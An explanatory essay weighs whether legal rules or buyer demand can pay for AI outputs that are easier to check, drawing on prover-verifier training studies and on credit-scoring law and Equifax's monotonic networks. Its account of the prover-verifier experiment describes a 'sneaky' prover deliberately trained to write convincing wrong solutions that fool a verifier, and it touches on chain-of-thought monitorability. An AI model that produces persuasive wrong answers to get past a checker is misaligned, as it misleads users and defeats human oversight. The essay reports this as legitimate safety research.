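# Whether legal and customer demand can pay for AI outputs that are easier to check

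## What checkable answers cost, and when a buyer would pay

The legibility tax is the accuracy an artificial intelligence (AI) model loses when its developers train it to give answers that others can check, rather than only to be correct. Legibility is how easily a person, or a weaker computer system the person trusts, can tell whether an answer is correct from the answer and the reasoning given with it. Researchers call the person or system that judges the answer the verifier.

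The trade-off between checkability and accuracy comes from how developers train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. After a model has learned from a large body of writing, developers often improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, the model gets no credit for working that a reader can follow, and its working can become impossible to check in a reasonable time even when the answer is right. Developers can add a reward for checkability, but the model may then get fewer answers right.

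Somebody has to bear the cost of those lost answers. A statute might require checkable output, or a court might hold a professional liable for errors that a check would have found. Government departments can write the requirement into their contracts, and some buyers may prefer a model they can check. It is far from clear that any of this demand is strong enough to cover the cost. Even where it is, developers may meet it by adding something around the model without changing the model itself.

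### Four things a buyer may want

Requests for "transparent" or "explainable" AI conflate several different things. For example, a system might report that a steel beam will carry a certain load. Its output is legible if it includes the span, load, formula and arithmetic, so that a junior engineer can redo the calculation and find a mistake. An explanation is an account of why the system gave its output, for instance that span and steel grade counted most. The engineer may understand this perfectly and still not know whether the beam will hold. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the output, rather than just giving a plausible story. A wrong answer can have a faithful explanation, which may be useful to the people who maintain the system. An audit trail is a stored record of inputs, outputs, software versions and approvals. It helps an investigator after the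 beam has failed but does little for the engineer beforehand.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, distinguish legibility from explainability in much the same way. Explainability, on their account, concerns how the model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well. Legibility concerns only whether a reader can verify the solution, so a system can have either property without the other.

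Experiments suggest that people and AI systems make better decisions together when the person can verify the system's advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, tabulated 29 comparisons from published studies in which an AI system advised a person who then made the decision. They recorded which showed "complementary performance", meaning that person and system together did better than either alone. In 24 of the comparisons, the explanation gave the person no way to verify the advice. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and the other three achieved it with only the advice and a confidence score, without an explanation. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. The pattern is clear, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were in.

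Their clearest example is a maze. To support its answer that a path exists from entrance to exit, the system highlights one, and a person can trace it in seconds without searching the maze. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, however, the person still doesn't know whether another path exists. By contrast, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the factors that weighed most in its prediction. The list describes the system's procedure but doesn't help a person tell whether the prediction is right.

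Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation improves a single decision, though it may help engineers debug the system. The studies they review also found no significant difference in how well people decided with inherently interpretable models or with post-hoc explanations, a distinction that regulators and vendors often stress. An inherently interpretable model is restricted to a form whose workings a person can read directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that estimates afterwards which inputs mattered to an unrestricted model.

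Language model researchers use "legibility" less consistently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for whether a human can follow a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. It uses "coverage" for whether that text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Checking an answer takes some of both, because readable text doesn't help a verifier if the decisive step is missing.

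### The prover-verifier experiment

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured the tax in an experiment. They used grade-school word problems with known answers, like working out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after someone sells 60% of them.

They first rewarded a large model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

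The alternative was a game between two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. The researchers defined success by two properties borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that developers have trained to mislead it. Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so the experiment aimed at approximations. Training went in rounds:

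1. The researchers trained the verifier on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learned to score the correct ones higher. In the main runs the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigned it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
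3. They put the new solutions, successful deceptions included, into the training data for a fresh verifier and started again.

The reward that worked best uses s, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch. If s is positive, the prover receives s when the solution's correctness fits its role and −s when it does not. Otherwise, the prover receives −1. A helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct answer that the verifier finds unconvincing, which pushes it towards readable working.

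Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training before it found wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover stayed accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

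They then tested whether solutions written for a small model also suit people. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution correct or incorrect. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions, dropped four judges who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. As the model trained only for correctness received more training, the judges became slower and less accurate on its solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. On the helpful prover's solutions, the judges improved from round to round and ended about as accurate as they had been on those of the original model, whose working resembled human-written mathematics.

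According to the same OpenAI summary, the legible model gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the other. The legible model therefore gave a quarter fewer right answers, which is a large loss on school arithmetic.

The 20-point figure may not hold in other settings. Kirchner and colleagues used one easy dataset, and their method needs problems with known answers. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker than the rest. It comes from a pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit, and the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The most important limitation for estimating cost is that the model used the same chain of thought to work out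 its answer and to justify it to the reader. The researchers say this may overstate the tax.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) finds a looser version of the same tension in newer models. The team collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave small models progressively longer opening portions of each text and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small ones less, with a weak correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but the most helpful ranked third for accuracy, so a model can do well on both. The study also compares different models from different companies. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses when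 its reasoning is made easier to follow would require training the same model two ways.

### Solving first and writing up afterwards

If the problem is that the same text must both work out the answer and justify it to a reader, the remedy is to separate the two tasks. Kirchner and colleagues themselves suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a justification that a reader can check. Kim and Lee built a version of this.

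Kim and Lee object that the earlier definition of completeness required the prover to be correct as well as convincing. A model may get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for those it gets right, so they ask only that the verifier accept an answer whenever it is correct. They first train a "solver" for correctness alone, then freeze it. A "translator" rewrites the solver's working for a small verifier, keeping the final answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the true answer so that it can argue for a different one, produces convincing wrong proofs for the verifier to train on.

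A translator rewarded only for persuasion would become good at defending the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee therefore turn the reward for an above-average verifier score into a penalty when the solver is wrong.

The solver alone got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, up from 9.6% for the untrained base model. With the translator added, the figure was 56.9%, so making the answers easier to check lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points in this test. A comparison model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier way reached 22.3%.

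These results are thin evidence for a large conclusion, though. The solver and translator were both built on Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, and the verifier on the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee observe that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured, which is encouraging, but they ran no test with human judges to measure whether people catch more errors. The comparison model may also have been at an unfair disadvantage because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not whether it makes solutions more legible to people.

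Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time in testing. The translator need not report how the solver reached that answer, so its output can be legible without accurately explaining the solver's reasoning. Such a system may work well for a buyer who wants to check answers, but it doesn't meet the needs of a regulator who wants to know what drove a decision.

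### Converting lost accuracy into a price

Accuracy points are an awkward unit for a seller. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, proposed a more useful one. An alignment tax is any loss of performance, extra development spending or delay in release that comes from making an AI system behave as people intend. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had similarly divided competition between AI systems into performance, cost and date, and noted that a system weak on one can survive where rivals compete mainly on another.

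For worse performance, Leike asks how much extra computing a developer must spend at the time of use to win the loss back. Suppose the safer model matches its rival only if it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer, a method known as best-of-2. It then costs twice as much to run, and the tax is 100%. His other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. (Counting only the runs beyond the first, as the best-of-2 example does, gives 30%.)

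In the arithmetic experiment, the result of the conversion depends heavily on how errors are distributed. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, at least one of two attempts would be correct 84% of the time. With a perfect judge to pick the correct answer, a 100% tax would more than close the gap to 80%. But real errors cluster. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, about a third of the problems in a round drew either all correct or all incorrect solutions across 128 attempts, and repetition doesn't help with a problem the model always gets wrong. The true price is therefore higher, and some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover at any price.

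OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later did similar accounting for reasoning that a monitor can check for misbehaviour. It describes a "monitorability tax", in which a developer runs a smaller model for longer and accepts more computing and slightly lower capability in exchange for reasoning that is easier to monitor.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where several companies sell models of similar ability, because a seller who is 10% more expensive could lose many customers over time. The risk is greater with customers who use a model through a programming interface, because they can easily switch supplier. He offers no sales data for this judgement. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he adds that other differences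 between the products could explain that.

He makes an exception for standards that an authority enforces on everyone, because no rival can then undercut a seller by avoiding the tax. But even a seller without competitors earns less from a less capable model, as Leike also mentions, because it is worth less to customers. Some changes made for users impose no tax. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to base models of similar size, so that "tax" was negative. Making a model's output more readable may sometimes have the same effect. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) kept a training reward that held the model's working to one language because people find it easier to read, even though the reward slightly reduced performance.

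### A break-even condition

The size of the tax is half of the problem. The other half is what a checkable answer is worth to the person buying it, and a small model of the purchase makes that concrete. Let a be the model's accuracy and V the value to the buyer of a correct answer. The buyer checks each answer at a cost k and catches a share d of the wrong ones. A wrong answer that the check catches is worth nothing, because the buyer discards it. One that slips through causes a loss L. The buyer's average value per answer is then

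aV − (1 − a)(1 − d)L − k.

The formula ignores false alarms, which are correct answers that the buyer rejects by mistake. If unclear working causes more false alarms, the formula makes the less legible model look better than it is.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) traded accuracy against usefulness in this way in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They gave a correct decision a value of 1, and subtracted β for a mistake and λ for the effort of working the problem out unaided. If a person working alone is right with probability h, accepting the system's advice is worthwhile only when its confidence is at least h − λ/(1 + β). Below that threshold the person does the work anyway, so the system's accuracy there is wasted. They trained models to maximise the team's expected value under this rule. On hospital mortality data, a simple model gave up 0.4 points of accuracy and expected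 value rose from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the value the team would have realised on the test cases fell from 0.800 to 0.765. A less accurate system can in principle be the better purchase, but it is harder to train one that is.

For the legibility tax, we can pair the two accuracies from the arithmetic experiment with catch rates. Nobody has measured catch rates in this form, so we use invented ones for illustration, with buyers catching 30% of the errors of the model trained only for correctness and 90% of the errors of the legible one.

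| System | Accuracy (a) | Errors caught (d) | Buyer's value before checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correctness | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8V − 0.14L |
| Trained for legibility | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6V − 0.04L |
| Trained for correctness, with a translator | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8V − 0.02L |

If checking costs the same for both single models, the legible one is worth more when 0.10L exceeds 0.2V, meaning that an uncaught error costs more than twice what a correct answer is worth. An error costs far less than that for a student checking homework, but may cost much more for a hospital or a law firm. At L = 10V, the model trained only for correctness has a value of −0.6V and is not worth using even if it is free, while the legible model is still worth 0.2V before the cost of checking.

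The threshold depends heavily on how much accuracy the legible model gives up. If it scores 75% instead of 60%, with the catch rate still at 90%, it is the better choice once L exceeds about 0.43V. If legible working saves the buyer 0.1V per answer in checking time, the original threshold of 2V falls to V. But the catch rate has to be high. A model that is wrong 40% of the time lets fewer errors through than its 80% rival only if more than 65% of its errors are caught. Below that rate, no value of L makes it the better choice when checking costs are equal.

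Laws and contracts change particular terms in this formula. Liability raises L for the buyer, who might otherwise leave the loss with a patient or client. A mandatory standard can take the less legible product off the market, which is Leike's exception. Buyers' own preferences affect how much they will pay for a higher d or a lower k, and experiments on what users give up for an explanation provide some idea of that amount.

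The last row of the table undermines the case for the tax. A translator that kept accuracy at 80% and raised the catch rate to 90% would beat the legible model at every positive V and L, unless running it added more than 0.2V + 0.02L to the cost of each answer. At L = 2V, where the two single models tie, the translator would be a better buy than either as long as it added less than 0.24V per answer. A buyer with a high L therefore has reason to pay for checkability, but will buy it from the cheapest supplier and accept lower accuracy only where no cheaper route gives the same checkability.

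Such places may exist. A translator needs reasons that can be put into words, and Kirchner and colleagues note that some conclusions are hard to justify that way. For example, people recognise a face without being able to explain to anyone else how they know it. A rule that requires a faithful account of what drove a decision may also exclude the translator and push developers towards models whose workings a person can read directly. The 90% figure is also an assumption that only a test with human judges could confirm.

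### Four questions for each case

A strict law or an eager customer is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that demand can pay the tax. Four questions sort the cases.

1. What does the law, contract or buyer demand: a way to check the answer, an explanation, a faithful explanation or an audit trail?
2. What is the cheapest way to supply it? A stored log or a link to a source may satisfy the demand without touching the model.
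3. Did the supplier give up accuracy, and if so, compared with what? The fair comparison is the best unrestricted model for the same task, which may turn out to be no better.
4. Did the design of the model change, or only the product around it?

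## Credit scoring in the United States: a duty to give reasons for refusal

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning was used to make them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for turning down an application. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. The duty binds every lender, so none can gain a competitive advantage by ignoring it. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, has designed a type of neural network around this requirement.

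However, lenders pay for the credit scores, while the applicants they refuse need the explanations. A lender has its own motives for understanding a model it uses to make lending decisions, but without the law it would have much less reason to explain a refusal to the applicant.

### What a lender must disclose

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

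The CFPB's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in the system, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If software scores the application first and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

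The commentary requires little beyond this. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Nor must it give a particular number of reasons. The CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help, so in practice the applicant may receive four short labels.

The duty to give reasons requires an explanation that is faithful in the narrow sense that it names the right factors, but it doesn't require the decision to be legible. Nobody can work out from four stated reasons whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant can, however, check the facts behind a reason and dispute, for example, a late payment that never happened.

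A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), matters to companies that sell credit scores. It entitles consumers to the "key factors" that lowered their score, normally up to four. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (Turner and McBurnett, 2019) notes that the statute requires these factors to be listed in order of their effect on that person's score. A score vendor therefore has to rank the model's inputs separately for each person, and a general account of what the model tends to weigh is not enough. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the two laws serve different purposes and that a list of key factors does not satisfy the ECOA duty. A lender may have refused for a reason that the score doesn't reflect.

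### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional scorecard makes it easy to give reasons for a refusal. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, describes the industry's standard method for finding these reasons, called "points below maximum". For each input, the software takes the value that would earn the most points, subtracts the applicant's value and multiplies the difference by the weight. The inputs that lost the applicant the most points become the reason codes on the notice.

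The CFPB's commentary names two other methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any method that gives results substantially similar to those of either one.

The choice can change the answer. In this invented scorecard, the applicant has 115 points and people near the pass mark average 175.

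| Input | Applicant's points | Highest possible | Average near pass mark | Below highest | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 90 | 85 | 40 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 80 | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Share of card limit used | 45 | 70 | 55 | 25 | 10 |

The main reason for refusal is the age of the oldest account if the applicant's score on each factor is compared with the maximum, but late payments if it is compared with the average for applicants near the pass mark. Both answers are accurate. Even a model that anyone could work through by hand therefore doesn't determine a single main reason, because the answer depends on the comparison used.

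Turner and McBurnett, who worked at Equifax, argue that scorecard practice also sacrifices accuracy. Reason codes assume that one input can change while the others stay fixed, but this isn't true of credit records, because everybody who was 60 days late with a payment was 30 days late first. A model that counts both kinds of lateness predicts better than a model that counts only one, but regression can't reliably divide the effect between two inputs that nearly always move together. In five simulated samples from the same process, the estimated weight on one of two such inputs ranged from −0.45 to 0.64. Reason codes would be meaningless if a weight's sign changed from sample to sample, so developers drop one of the inputs and lose any extra information it held.

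It is not obvious that the law requires this sacrifice. Turner and McBurnett write that the industry "has interpreted regulations to require explanatory modeling techniques", and they quote a Federal Reserve statement that Regulation B neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore be the price of caution. (They were also promoting a patent-pending alternative, so they had an interest in finding the old practice wanting.)

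### NeuroDecision: one direction for each input

A neural network passes its inputs through one or more layers of "hidden" nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum, applies a nonlinear function to it and passes on the result. This allows the network to capture effects that a scorecard misses, such as a high card balance mattering more for someone who is already behind on a loan. But an input also affects the score through many paths, some of which may raise the score while others lower it.

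Points below maximum then becomes hard to compute. The patent document *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, whose earliest application dates from 2015, sets out the difficulty. Let f be the scoring formula, xᵢ the applicant's value for input i, and xᵢᵐ the value of that input that gives the highest score. The points lost on input i are

f(x₁ᵐ, …, xᵢᵐ, …, xₙᵐ) − f(x₁ᵐ, …, xᵢ, …, xₙᵐ).

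For a scorecard, this reduces to βᵢ(xᵢᵐ − xᵢ), where βᵢ is the weight. The best value is always at one end of the input's range. In an unrestricted network, the best value may lie in the middle of the range and may depend on all the other inputs. The inventors considered searching for it impractical across millions of consumers while a lender waits for a score.

Their solution is to make the network monotonic, which means that the score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as a given input increases. The best value then returns to one end of the range, and the formula above becomes simple to apply. Developers get there by trial and correction:

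1. They examine each input by itself in past data and record whether default becomes more or less common as it rises. They transform or discard inputs with no consistent direction.
2. They train the network and calculate how fast the score changes with each input, for every person in the sample. In a network with one hidden layer, the rate for input i is the sum over hidden nodes j of βᵢⱼδⱼHⱼ(1 − Hⱼ). Here βᵢⱼ is the weight from the input to the node, δⱼ the weight from the node to the score, and Hⱼ the node's output, between 0 and 1.
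3. If the direction disagrees with the past data for anyone in the sample, they remove an input, or change the number of nodes or layers, and train again.

The last factor in the sum, Hⱼ(1 − Hⱼ), is always positive, so the sum can change sign only when the products βᵢⱼδⱼ have different signs. This can't happen in a network with a single hidden node, which has only one such product for each input. The procedure is therefore certain to end, though it could leave a very simple network in the worst case.

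Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice* describes a later version that builds the restriction into training. Developers first flip inputs where necessary so that all of them should push the result the same way. They then multiply the weights along each path through the network. A negative product means the path pushes the result the wrong way, so training penalizes every such path until none remains. Without negative paths, each input pushes the result in the same direction for any applicant. This is a stronger guarantee than the patent's check, which tested only the people in the sample.

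The effect of some inputs on risk changes direction. In the UK data, people who used about 10% to 20% of their card limit defaulted less often than those who used either less or more. Equifax therefore split card use into two inputs, one that counts use up to 10% and one that counts use above 10%, each with its own fixed direction. Developers can handle such a change within the restriction, but they have to find it beforehand.

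A person still can't read a restricted network. McBurnett and colleagues built one for subprime car loans that has 56 inputs and a hidden layer. The restriction guarantees only the direction of each effect, because reason codes need that property. The patent lists ECOA, Regulation B and the FCRA among the rules the method complies with. The legal duty therefore influenced the model's design as well as the paperwork around it.

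### The same applicant in two networks

An invented example shows what the restriction does. Let u be the share of a card limit in use and d the amount past due, both scaled from 0 to 1. More of either should lower the score. The pass mark is 700. Each network has two hidden nodes, A and B. To keep the arithmetic easy, a node outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise.

The unrestricted network has learned these weights:

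A = u + d, B = max(0, d − u), score = 700 − 200A + 300B.

The amount past due lowers the score through A and raises it through B. Whenever d is larger than u, the increase is larger than the decrease. The highest possible score, 800, goes to a person with no card balance and the largest amount past due in the data.

Now take an applicant with card use u = 0.1 and arrears d = 0.4, who scores 690. The lender refuses the application and calculates how many points each factor takes off the maximum score of 800. With d at 1, the value that gives the highest score, card use of 0.1 lowers the score to 750, a loss of 50 points. With u at 0, its highest-scoring value, arrears of 0.4 lower the score to 740, a loss of 60. The notice therefore lists "amount past due" as the first reason. A sensible applicant would respond by paying off the arrears, but the score would then fall to 680, because the 60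 points were lost for owing too little.

In the restricted network, every path lowers the score:

A = u + d, B = max(0, u + d − 0.4), score = 800 − 200A − 300B.

The best score is still 800, but it now belongs to someone with no card balance and no arrears. The same applicant scores 670, losing 80 points for the amount past due and 20 for card use. If the applicant pays off the arrears, the score rises to 780 and the application passes. (The two losses add up to 100, although the applicant is 130 points below the maximum. The other 30 come from having both problems at once, which the method doesn't assign to either.)

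Both notices give the same two reasons in the same order. The commentary lets a lender leave out the direction of an effect, so the applicant cannot tell the nonsensical notice from the sensible one. The nonsensical notice is still accurate, because the unrestricted network did deduct points for small arrears. The commentary requires a lender to give the actual reason even where its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, so on a plain reading both notices would comply with Regulation B.

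The restriction adds advice that an applicant can follow. Turner and McBurnett think the FCRA's provision on key factors implies that reasons must be "logical and actionable", though the statutory text they quote requires only the elements that lowered the score, in order of importance. If they are right, the law requires something like NeuroDecision. Otherwise, the restriction exceeds the legal duty, and a lender would need other reasons to adopt it, such as having fewer confused customers or a model that doesn't raise people's scores when they fall behind on payments.

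### What the restriction costs

The figures in this table come from Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision. Most are Gini coefficients, which measure how well a score ranks people who repay above people who default. A Gini of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 100 means it is perfect. XGBoost is a widely used method that adds up the results of many small decision trees.

| Data | Ordinary scorecard | Unrestricted | Restricted | Source |
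|---|---|---|---|---|
| European personal loans, Gini | not reported | 42.4 (XGBoost) | 42.1 (NeuroDecision) | McBurnett and colleagues |
| Spanish consumer loans, gain over scorecard | baseline | 3.5% (XGBoost), 1.9% (network) | 2.6% (XGBoost), 2.0% (NeuroDecision) | Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) |
| UK prime borrowers, Gini | 55.80 | 55.40 (network) | 56.49 (NeuroDecision) | Equifax |
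| UK subprime borrowers, Gini | 32.86 | 31.05 (network) | 30.45 (NeuroDecision) | Equifax |

The Spanish and UK rows show results from "out-of-time" tests, in which developers train a model on older loans and test it on later ones. This kind of test matters most to lenders, because they always have to judge new applicants using data on past loans.

On the European personal loans, the restriction lowered the Gini score by 0.3 points, less than 1% of the total, and the restricted model needed 30 inputs where XGBoost used 80. The Spanish results come from an Equifax project that used data from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank, under the supervision of the Bank of Spain. There, NeuroDecision slightly outperformed an unrestricted network, but compared with the best unrestricted model it lost 1.5 percentage points of a possible 3.5-point gain. A restricted version of XGBoost lost only 0.9. A vendor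 that compares its product with an unrestricted network will therefore report no loss in performance, even though a lender that could otherwise have used XGBoost has a small one.

Small differences in ranking can be worth a lot of money. Equifax reports that NeuroDecision reduced the rate of declined applicants by 25% without exceeding the bank's accepted level of risk. It also considered the Spanish gains unusually low, because the bank's scorecard was already good and the most important inputs had nearly linear effects.

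A restriction can improve accuracy because it stops a network from learning chance patterns in the old data. McBurnett and colleagues claim that unrestricted networks have done worse than NeuroDecision in every out-of-time test they have conducted. Equifax's own UK test on subprime borrowers seems to contradict them, because the unrestricted network beat the restricted one and the old scorecard beat both. Equifax warns that those results may be unreliable. On loans held back from the same period as the training data, NeuroDecision did best, with 34.19 against 31.50 for the scorecard.

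The unrestricted networks may also have been a weak comparison. In their car-loan test, McBurnett and colleagues let the unrestricted network fit its training data as closely as possible. A competent developer would limit the fit, because fitting old data that closely tends to hurt performance on new data. Any ordinary precaution against overfitting might have produced some of the benefit that they attribute to the restriction.

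Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reached a similar conclusion from outside the industry. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that people wrongly assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When the inputs are meaningful, as the entries in a credit file are, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared data. Her theoretical argument is that when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

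Rudin had tried this on credit data, as she and Joanna Radin describe in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams had to build an unrestricted model of home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team found that deep neural networks and older statistical methods differed in accuracy by less than 1%, so it submitted a model that people could read instead.

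Both bodies of evidence suggest that the legibility tax in credit scoring is low, far below the 20 points in the arithmetic experiment with language models. But tables of a few dozen meaningful inputs are an easy case, so this result is not a good guide to images or free text, where no single input has a natural direction.

### Reasons computed afterwards

A lender can avoid even this small loss by using the model that predicts best and computing the reasons for refusal separately. McBurnett and colleagues tested two ways to compute these reasons.

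The cruder method is a proxy, a simple model used to explain the scores of a complicated one. They fitted a logistic regression to the same inputs as a NeuroDecision network. Among people to whom the network gave a score of 400, the proxy's scores ran from 348 to 563. The two models' lists of main reasons differed in content or order for 95% of consumers. In one case the network had deducted most for the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's main reason was card use, which wasn't among the network's top four. A lender that relied on the proxy in that case would name a factor that had little to do with the score, which looks like a breach of the duty to describe the factors actually scored. The 95% figure overstates the problem, though, because it counts even a swap between the third and fourth reasons as a mismatch.

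A more sophisticated method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The software starts from a reference set of inputs, switches them one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the score changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders. The averages add up exactly to the difference between the reference score and the applicant's.

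The contributions depend on the reference used. Suppose an applicant scores 600 and the average person scores 675. With the average person as the reference, the contributions sum to −75, typically as a mixture of pluses and minuses. They describe how the applicant differs from the average person, which isn't quite the same as why the lender refused. With the maximum score of 850 as the reference, the contributions sum to −250. In a monotonic model, none of these can be positive, and they work much like points below maximum.

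The unrestricted network in the example above shows how much the choice of reference can change the reasons. If the reference is the network's best case (no card balance and the largest arrears, scoring 800), SHAP assigns −50 to card use and −60 to the arrears. If the reference is a clean record (no card balance and no arrears, scoring 700), it assigns −35 to card use and +25 to the arrears. Both sets of figures add up correctly, but the arrears are the main reason for refusal in the first and count in the applicant's favour in the second. For the restricted network, the clean record is also the best case, so the two references are the same. SHAP assigns −95 to the arrears and −35 to card use, which accounts for all 130 points.

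McBurnett and colleagues treat results like these as a case against unrestricted models. In one of their examples, SHAP revealed that an XGBoost model rewarded people whose loan payments were high relative to their income. Their evidence doesn't show that SHAP misreported anything, since the model apparently did reward such people. The researchers seem to accept this when they conclude that the problem lies in how developers build a model rather than in how they explain it. They also report that 99.79% of the reasons from an unrestricted network differed in content or order from NeuroDecision's. This shows only that the two models work differently. It would count against the unrestricted network only if NeuroDecision's reasons were already known to be right.

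Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation is more fundamental. An explanation that always agreed with the original model would be the original model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. This objection applies fully to proxies but less clearly to SHAP, which summarises a single decision and gets the total right. SHAP's weakness is more that it has to score invented people, such as somebody who has been 60 days late but never 30. An unrestricted model may give odd scores to combinations absent from its training data, and those scores affect the explanation.

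FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some could identify inputs that actually drove the refusals, even in complex models, but no single tool was best for every purpose. A lender can therefore probably get adequate reasons for an unrestricted model's refusals if it chooses and checks the tool carefully.

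Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision, has tried to recover the accuracy lost to the one-direction rule by applying the rule to broad concepts instead of individual inputs. In the method that Turner and McBurnett propose, the model keeps inputs that move together, and a statistical technique called factor analysis sorts them into concepts such as delinquency. Only the concept has to push the score in the right direction, and the notice cites the concept as the reason. If βᵢ is the weight on input i, σᵢ its spread and ℓᵢₚ its link to concept p, then the sum of βᵢσᵢℓᵢₚ over all the inputs must have the correct sign. A single input may therefore push the score in the wrong direction as long as the sum is still correct. According to Turner and McBurnett, applying this method to NeuroDecision improves prediction further.

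*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, models a lender that chooses a prediction formula and a regulator that can take in only a limited amount of information about it. The regulator's aims differ somewhat from the lender's. The paper shows that requiring formulas simple enough for the regulator to understand completely is inefficient if the two sides' aims don't differ too much and the best formula is complex. The regulator does better to allow complex formulas and audit them for the specific problem it fears, such as a racial disparity. General-purpose explanations do poorly because they use their limited detail to describe the formula's average behaviour. In an application to consumer lending, complex formulas with targeted audits outperformed simple, transparent ones by the standards of both the lender and the regulator.

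This result is a strong argument against requiring every lender to make its AI outputs easier to check, at least where the aim is to catch discrimination. The argument is weaker where the aim is to help people who have been refused credit, because an audit for disparities doesn't show them which entry in their credit file to correct.

### How the legal pressure has changed since 2022

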